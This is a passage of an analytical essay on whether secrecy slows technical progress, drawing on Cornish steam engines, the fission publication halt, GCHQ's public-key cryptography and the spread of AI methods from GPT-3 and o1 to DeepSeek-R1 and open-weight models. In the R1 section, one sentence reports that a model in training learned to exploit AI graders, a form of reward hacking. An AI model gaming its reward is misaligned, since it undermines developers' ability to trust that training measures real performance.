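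A laboratory with a new capability method might make the same argument, but it would need to know whose work secrecy slows. In the wartime study, small firms lost the most. In the strictest comparison of patent libraries, only small and young companies clearly gained from better access. If AI follows the same pattern, secrecy will hold back independent researchers and small developers more than rival laboratories or governments. Secrecy could still be useful if the main danger is a large number of careless developers, but it would do much less against a hostile state and would hinder many safety researchers outside the laboratories.

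Secrecy is also more useful when a delay is enough. The wartime orders seem to have suppressed follow-on work for a few years, after which inventors treated the secret patents much like any others. Keeping a capability method secret for a few years could be valuable if defenders use the time to prepare. But other developers could most need a safety technique during those years, especially since a technique designed for one generation of models may not work on the next.

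For dual-use methods, a figure like the 15% fall in the chance of citation could combine a large loss of safety work with a small loss of capability work, or the reverse. Telling these two cases apart would require sorting the later inventions by what people used them for, which none of these studies did.

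## Case histories: steam engines, nuclear fission and public-key cryptography

The natural experiments measure how secrecy affected large numbers of inventions on average, but they show little about how people kept a particular secret or how it got out. Historians have studied three cases closely enough to answer those questions. Cornish mine owners published the performance of their steam engines every month. Nuclear physicists tried to stop publishing as war approached. British government mathematicians kept a new kind of encryption secret while academics discovered it independently.

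### Cornish engines under Watt's patent

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, flooded easily, and their owners used steam engines to pump out the water. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The best of the early Newcomen engines reached about 9.5 million in 1772. James Watt's engine, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot, reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

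Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They charged mine owners a third of the savings on coal compared with a Newcomen engine.

Other engineers knew about the condenser but could not legally use it without permission. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but it needed Watt's condenser to perform at its best. Edward Bull built simplified Watt engines without a licence. When Boulton and Watt sued, Bull argued that Watt's patent was invalid because it did not describe the invention well enough. The dispute ended in 1799, when the courts upheld the patent a year before it expired.

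Nuvolari thinks Watt's patent greatly held back steam technology, and the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine claimed that it delayed the Industrial Revolution by up to two decades. Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, replied that this claim rests on a distorted summary of the historical record. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure steam engines came only after 1800, but blame other causes, including a common belief that such engines were too dangerous. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license.

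The end of the patent did not bring rapid progress by itself. Mine owners were content to stop paying royalties, and they neglected their engines for about ten years. At Dolcoath mine in 1811, one pumping engine had a duty of 13 million. Two others had a duty of only 8 million, lower than that of the best Newcomen engine of 1772.

### The monthly engine reports

In 1811 a group of mine managers began sponsoring a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, named after its first compiler, Joel Lean. It ran until 1904 and listed each engine's duty, its technical details and how the mine ran it, so readers learned something about methods as well as results. In 1812 the engineer Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine and let others copy it. Most later Cornish engines followed its layout.

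The economist Robert Allen called this kind of arrangement "collective invention", in which rival firms freely share technical information and each builds on what the others have learned. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, gives several reasons why it suited Cornwall. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbouring mine's engine improved. Engineers worked for one mine after another and wanted a reputation. Until the late 1840s, engineers with the best single engine in the *Reporter* also tended to have more engines listed there. Nobody had a theory that explained why high-pressure steam saved so much fuel, so engineers learned by making small changes and comparing the results.

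AI training also depends heavily on trial and error, but a laboratory has more to lose than the mines did by sharing its methods with a rival. The mines sold copper and tin, and a better engine only reduced their costs, whereas a laboratory sells access to the model that its training method produced.

Efficiency rose quickly once the reports began. The engineer William Pole reported in 1844 that average duty had risen from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million, and the best engines' duty from 47 million to more than 100 million. Dolcoath's coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, even though the mine was running more steam machinery.

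Cornish engineers also largely stopped patenting. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari counts 12 Cornish patents among the 128 British steam-engine patents up to 1812 (9.4%), but only 9 among the 1,007 between 1813 and 1852 (0.9%). Mine owners disliked patented engines. When Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall in 1812 with a patented engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings, most owners waited until the patent expired in 1818.

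### How much of the gain came from sharing

Nuvolari credits the reports with markedly faster progress, but other things changed too. High-pressure engines arrived in Cornwall at almost the same time as the first reports. The mines were expanding, and every new engine was a chance to try a new design. Some of the early improvement probably made up for the years of neglect. The reports also continued long after the improvement stopped. Average duty began to fall in the late 1840s, probably because the mines burned poorer coal and pumped from more slanting shafts.

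Historians also disagree about how reliable the figures are. Mine managers chose whether to have an engine reported, and only about half of Cornwall's engines appeared in the mid-1830s, so the published averages may be too high. Bridget Howard argues that the *Reporter* was Woolf's idea and that he wanted it to advertise his engines. In 1827 two of Lean's sons began to publish separate reports, and Howard suspects that they had quarrelled over favours to Woolf. Nuvolari checked the engines that moved to the new report and found no major change in their duty. Woolf's two-cylinder design had also gained no advantage from the published results of a trial against a cheaper single-cylinder engine ordered in 1825. The results were equal, and mines then chose the cheaper design. But a later engineer, William West, distrusted the figures enough to move all his engines to a rival report.

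Many engineers elsewhere did not believe these published figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although the best Cornish engines had already passed 80 million. Manufacturers in northern England, who had coal nearby and less reason to save it, mostly kept Watt's low-pressure engines until the late 1840s. According to *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009), people discussed the Cornish engine's fuel savings widely from the start, but the engine itself did not spread widely. Publishing a method may therefore do little to spread it among people who doubt it or have no pressing use for it.

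Duty measured fuel use, so an efficient engine could still have a dangerous boiler. In 1855 steam users in Manchester founded an association to prevent boiler explosions and save fuel, using the *Reporter* as a model. Members could read every result, but the association identified firms by number and named them only with their consent. AI laboratories could share risk findings in a similar way. However, only a small proportion of steam users joined, so anonymity alone may not persuade companies to take part.

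### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

Fear of what an enemy might do with the knowledge was the main reason for secrecy about nuclear fission, though it had played no part in decisions to publish or withhold engine designs in Cornwall. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the story from the physicists' letters and later interviews. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few friendly countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

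In December 1938 scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research team in Paris. Szilard warned that a chain reaction could lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might need to stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

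Enrico Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then asked the French to join a wider scheme. Scientists would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent physicists in Britain and a rival American group agreed to cooperate.

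Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945, states that he apparently refused because a single letter had been published, but Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team did not expect everyone to keep an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They feared losing credit and money to rivals who published. They thought copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway, and that a bomb was many years away. An American press report had also convinced them that the secret was out, although it concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission.

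On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. The paper convinced many physicists that one was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

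Secrecy might have been more likely to work than the French thought. They believed scientists everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. A laboratory can overestimate how soon someone else will publish, which is another reason to be careful with the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard. Still, German physicists already knew about fission and might have made the measurement within months.

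### The unpublished graphite result

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, a physicist who had worked in parallel with Fermi remembered the earlier period as "a kind of collaboration by publication".

In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as one. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and the result stayed secret.

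German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory drew a similar conclusion. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Quist's conclusion in discussing whether governments could classify AI research as they did atomic research.

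The effect of this secret is hard to judge because the Germans also made a mistake. If they had measured carbon correctly, withholding the American figure would have made no difference. Publishing the figure might not have changed the outcome either. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle recognised that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad result, but army officials considered purer graphite too expensive. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed years of industrial work to make a bomb.

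Secrecy also kept useful information from allies. Members of the French team who escaped to England in 1940 continued to favour heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weart thinks the American result could have changed their approach too. Szilard's original scheme would have avoided this by letting friendly laboratories exchange manuscripts.

Withholding also relied on scientists to recognise which results were dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard about a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper, but in June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the connection with fission, published their observation of the first step in the same process.

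After protests from other physicists, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and sent sensitive ones only to a limited group. Breit expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled what American scientists could publish on fission, without a government order. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. AI researchers lose a similar chance if their employer will not let them publish.

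### Silence as a signal

The halt in publication itself gave information away. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium can undergo fission on its own. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books calls the paper highly significant but says that it became publicly "invisible" after it appeared. In early 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for responses. He found none and noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

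Flerov was right about the Americans, but his letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Soviet spies in London had already sent Moscow information on British bomb research in autumn 1941. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered scientists to resume work on uranium, and historians cannot separate the letter's influence from that of the spies.

Szilard had drawn a similar conclusion on much weaker evidence. In January 1939 he learned that a physicist visiting Columbia from Paris had received a telegram describing Joliot's experiments as secret, and he assumed that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot soon was, but he had not begun those experiments when the physicist left Paris. Weart could not establish what the telegram was about.

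If a laboratory regularly publishes on a topic and suddenly stops, its rivals may guess that it has found something valuable, which gives them some idea of its capabilities but not of the training method. A laboratory that publishes little about any of its methods reveals much less by withholding one. Selective secrecy is better for outside researchers than general secrecy, but it can also show rivals where to look.

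Once the Soviet project was under way, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, passed it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The secrecy that Breit's committee began had kept information from the public, but it could not prevent a trusted insider from passing it on.

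According to CERN Courier, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned that the ideas behind the atomic bomb could not be kept secret and that many nations could build bombs if they could get the fissionable material. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that material is the computing power needed for a large training run.

### A cryptographic discovery made twice

British mathematicians kept their work on public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, but others independently discovered and published much of it within a few years. Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it, so strangers can communicate securely.

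Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Academics in the United States later found them independently.

| Idea | Secret British work | Public discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption is possible without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
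| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| The method now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) dates Ellis's paper to 1960, but The Aperiodical reports that the papers GCHQ later released are from 1970. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned GCHQ's account, according to a note with an online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), but Schneier wrote that experts believed it. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel.

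The academics did much more with the idea. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes the two ideas as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. By contrast, the earliest military device Schneier could find that used public-key cryptography was a secure telephone from the 1980s, long after academics had published on the subject.

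Schneier explains this by saying that GCHQ was thinking about armies. An army can distribute keys through its chain of command, and soldiers, unlike businesses and private citizens, rarely need to send secret messages to strangers. He says that the British therefore did not see their discovery as a way to solve key distribution, and that they did not think of digital signatures.

This may be too harsh. A cryptography text from O'Reilly says that Ellis, in his own history of the work, claimed the same motivation as Diffie and Hellman, and that the secrecy of intelligence agencies worked against the inventors. The amount of computation required may also have mattered, since Ellis's first scheme was thoroughly impractical. But secrecy limited how many people could look for better versions and new uses. A laboratory that keeps a safety technique to itself could similarly miss uses that matter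 more to other developers than to its own staff.

The public probably lost little in this case, because academics made the discoveries before many people used computer networks. If the academics had taken another twenty years, the loss would have been much greater. Secrecy also had a possible benefit, since strong encryption protects criminals and hostile states as well as ordinary users, but nothing suggests that GCHQ's secrecy delayed their access to it by more than a few years.

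### Why famous cases are a poor guide to typical effects

Historians can study a secret only once it has come out. Public-key cryptography is a well-known example of rediscovery because GCHQ eventually released its papers. Historians cannot count any discovery that an agency still keeps secret and nobody else has made. The known cases may therefore make secrets seem shorter-lived than they usually are.

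Examples of successful sharing have a similar problem. Cornwall attracts attention because its engines improved so much and the *Reporter* left such good records. The other industries Nuvolari mentions give mixed evidence. Lyon's silk makers shared their techniques and flourished in the nineteenth century, while London's relied on patents and secrecy and eventually collapsed. But Birmingham's metalworkers also relied on patents and secrecy, and theirs was one of the most inventive industries in Britain. Nuvolari suggests that the kind of technology matters. Sharing may help most when progress comes from many small improvements to a complicated system, as it did with Cornish engines and often does in AI training.

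The fission case was also unusual because the danger was obvious to several of the people involved, only a few laboratories could do the key experiments, and the war gave their scientists a common enemy. AI laboratories disagree about how dangerous their methods are and compete for the same customers. Szilard's campaign shows that scientists can withhold results without a government order, and Joliot's refusal shows how one laboratory can undo such an effort. Researchers would have to follow many AI methods from first use to spread, including ones that never became famous, to estimate how often either happens in AI.

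## Observed spread of AI capability methods

Researchers have tracked too few AI methods as they spread to say how long one typically stays secret. But they know a good deal about two cases, GPT-3 and the reasoning model o1, and several groups now measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This evidence suggests that hiding a capability method delays a well-funded rival by months rather than years. Smaller developers take longer, but mostly because they lack computing power.

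### How methods get out

The simplest way for a capability method to spread is through a published paper. OpenAI's paper on its 2020 large language model, GPT-3, listed the model's hyperparameters, the settings that control a training run. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, based its own model's settings on them instead of searching for good values itself. Ben Cottier estimates in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that this saved EleutherAI about a month.

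Rivals can also rediscover a method. OpenAI kept secret how it trained models to reason, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to do it, and Moonshot described a similar method on the same day. Both companies had the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible, because OpenAI had already shown it.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They could use what they had learned without copying any files.

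Another route is distillation, which copies a model's abilities rather than the methods used to train it. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models, which became much better at reasoning. Distilling a rival's model is more controversial. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells such models and objects to loopholes in US export controls.

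The last route is theft. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files described chips and the software that links them for large training runs, rather than how to train a particular model. Successful thieves rarely reveal their thefts, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common theft is.

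### GPT-3: a public method that spread slowly

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published much of the method in May 2020. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out how long others took to match it and what held them back.

Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks.

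The main obstacle to building a model comparable to GPT-3 was the cost of computing power. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. The next obstacle was expertise, since a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). Data was much cheaper, and most of the necessary ideas were public. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory was publicly known to have built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's publication.

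DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably making models bigger would improve them. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up its spread, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. A laboratory that announces a striking new ability but hides the method may therefore give its closest competitors most of what they need.

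Technical details mattered more to weaker developers. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks. The wartime secrecy orders likewise hurt small firms most.

Meta could read the method from the start, so the 23 months do not measure the effect of secrecy. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken six months to discover either those laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a range of one to 18 months. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves with more computing power and data. OpenAI waited about four months before publishing the GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind waited about nine with Gopher, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks that both delays slowed the spread significantly, but did not estimate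 by how much. Many of the study's figures are rough guesses, based on public records and conversations with about 30 experts.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about its next major advance in method. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, the full o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

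According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained its o1 model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. The announcement included a few examples of o1's reasoning and graphs showing that it improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It left out the algorithm, the training problems and the way OpenAI assigned rewards.

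OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users and showed them only a summary. One reason was safety, because OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning uncensored so it could monitor it for signs of manipulation, but did not want users to see it in that form. It also cited "competitive advantage", since rivals could have trained their own models on the full text.

DeepSeek (2024) put the first rival, a preview of R1, online on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. It claimed that R1 matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. On the AIME, R1 scored 52.5% to o1-preview's 44.6%, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning. It released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with downloadable weights and a paper on the training method.

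Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that they first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward *r* for reaching the correct result and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation.

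Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive *A* and less likely to write the others. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but it began to check its work and try other approaches, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

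OpenAI's secrecy covered only some of what DeepSeek needed:

| What DeepSeek needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The idea of having a model write out its steps | Papers published by 2022 |
| An economical reinforcement learning algorithm | A paper by DeepSeek's own researchers, early 2024 |
| A capable model to start from | DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had already built |
| Evidence that reinforcement learning on written reasoning works at scale | OpenAI's announcement |
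| A reward that the model could not easily game | DeepSeek's experiments |
| A way to turn a good reasoner into a readable, general assistant | DeepSeek's experiments |

The experiments took considerable work. DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model to grade the reasoning, because the model in training learned to exploit such graders. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its answers, so DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and further rounds of training. But its researchers had published their algorithm about seven months before o1 appeared, so they were already working on similar problems. They learned from OpenAI's announcement that this line of research was worth much more effort.

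DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that the company did not add such text on purpose. Those answers could have improved the starting model, but they do not explain how R1-Zero learned to reason at length, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. Outsiders can read and test DeepSeek's method, but they cannot verify its account of the data.

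After 130 days, DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI on some tests but not others. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above the figure OpenAI had announced for o1. R1 did not match o1-preview on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model had done so 11 months after o1-preview's release. DeepSeek seems to have found the central idea quickly, but some of the abilities OpenAI had built with it took much longer to reproduce.

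### How far open-weight models trail

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones varies from release to release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

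Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this kind of comparison for every day in a period and averages the lags. It resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, a standard that favors open-weight models. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months by this standard and six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Later comparisons listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found longer lags for particular skills.

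| What the researchers compared | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability on 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| General ability on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
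| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

Cyber capabilities matter more for misuse than average capability does, so the shortest figures may understate how much time defenders have. Public benchmarks can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests.

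Unreleased models are another reason why these figures are too low. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the measured lag is three months, but counting from when the laboratory finished its model gives six. DeepMind finished Gopher a year before it published the paper. Some closed models never come out, and Epoch notes that laboratories may hold back their best ones for safety or commercial reasons. Open-weight developers also finish models before releasing them, so the true lag is longer only if closed laboratories wait longer, as they probably do when they spend months on safety testing.

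scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between this backward-looking lag and a forward-looking one, the time a follower still needs to reach today's frontier. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a method would want to know the second, which nobody can measure yet. The past suggests a wide range. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023, but the lag varied between four and 14 months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI do not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in 13 months. A gap in scores can also shrink because leading models have nearly reached the top of a test, so lags in time are a better guide.

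Commey had to assume how long criminal groups would take to obtain frontier capabilities. They may take longer if they have no data centre and need a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Computing power or better methods

Hiding a method delays only rivals with enough computing power to use it, so it matters how much of AI progress has come from more computing power and how much from better methods.

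*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much past progress came from better methods and how much from more computing power. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but growth in computing power contributed even more to the overall improvement. The transformer, which saved the most computing power for large models in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, was also a published method.

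Cottier's cost estimates for GPT-3 support the same conclusion. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid for GPT-3 two years earlier. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, could account for most of that fall. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model produced published scaling laws that showed how to balance a model's size against its training data. Cottier estimates that following them would also have cut the computing power needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds. That saving would have been enough for a developer with a third of the chips previously needed, but not for one with a hundredth.

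More recent models are harder to explain by computing power. Epoch's data allow a rough comparison of two pairs:

| Earlier closed model | Later open-weight model | Time between releases | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (score 126) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 21 months | about 6 times |
| GPT-5 (150) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | under 6 months | about 11 times |

At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, better methods would cut the computing power needed sixfold in about 21 months, which fits the first pair. An elevenfold cut would take about 28 months, yet Moonshot came close to GPT-5 in less than six months. Perhaps methods now improve much faster, or Moonshot gained from distillation or from tuning its model to the benchmarks. The estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, may also be wrong. In any case, having less computing power for training no longer seems to keep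 a skilled developer far behind.

However, training runs are only part of what laboratories spend on computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Laboratories use much of their computing for experiments to find out which methods work. A follower that learns which methods work can skip many of those experiments, so secrecy about methods could be worth more than the cost of a single training run suggests.

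### Why the lag is short

A short lag could mean that secrets leak, that rivals easily rediscover methods, or that published research already contains most of what they need. A laboratory would respond to leaks by improving security, and to distillation by restricting what users can extract from a model. If rediscovery is easy, keeping a method secret achieves little once the result is public.

Leaks probably explain some of the catching up. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation makes the last and most expensive part of the gap cheaper to close, but that Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own. Sequoia invests in technology companies, so, like Anthropic, it is not neutral. The longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs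 may do well on familiar tasks and worse on unfamiliar ones. But it is equally consistent with Epoch's explanation about tuning. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek stole o1's method.

The case for easy rediscovery is stronger when rivals know what to look for. Two Chinese companies published similar reasoning methods within 130 days of o1-preview's release. Before GPT-3, by contrast, other laboratories had the means to build such a model but had not, and Cottier found little sign that anyone discovered it independently. A demonstration seems to save rivals much of the time needed to choose a direction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a closed laboratory pulls ahead and others identify, reverse engineer and replicate its advance. For example, DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, but by then o1 had advanced the frontier.

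Published research supplied most of the parts for R1. The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as scaling up known areas, such as data and network design, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Followers' average lag grew only slightly as the leading laboratories stopped publishing, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, according to Epoch. The increase should have been considerably larger if followers depended mainly on those laboratories' papers. One reason it was small may be that followers publish their own methods. Once DeepSeek had described how it trained R1, every other developer could use the method, regardless of what OpenAI disclosed.

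Published research and OpenAI's demonstration explain R1 better than leaks do. The evidence on the 2026 models is too limited to rank the explanations, partly because their developers do not say how much they used distillation. The small change in the average lag does not prove that secrecy failed, because Chinese laboratories gained money and experience over those years and might have caught up completely if American laboratories had kept publishing.

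### Open developers that have become more secretive

Some of the companies that helped keep the lag short now withhold the weights of their best models. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. According to Epoch's data, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through Meta's own service, and some of Alibaba's larger Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, are available only through Alibaba's. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scored about 152. If more companies withhold weights, the measured lag of open-weight models will grow even if rival laboratories are no further behind. The trend is not uniform, since Amazon released Ergo's weights in December 2026.

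Even the companies that still release weights rarely reveal everything about their training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight models and found that none came with a full account of its training data. DeepSeek's R1 paper described the reinforcement learning in unusual detail, but another developer trying to reproduce the model would still have to assemble the data.

Closed laboratories may also find advantages that do not depend on secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by continuously training models on user feedback. A developer with few users would gain little from the publication of that method, as happened when GPT-3's method was published and developers with few chips could make little use of it.

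## What laboratories publish and withhold about safety

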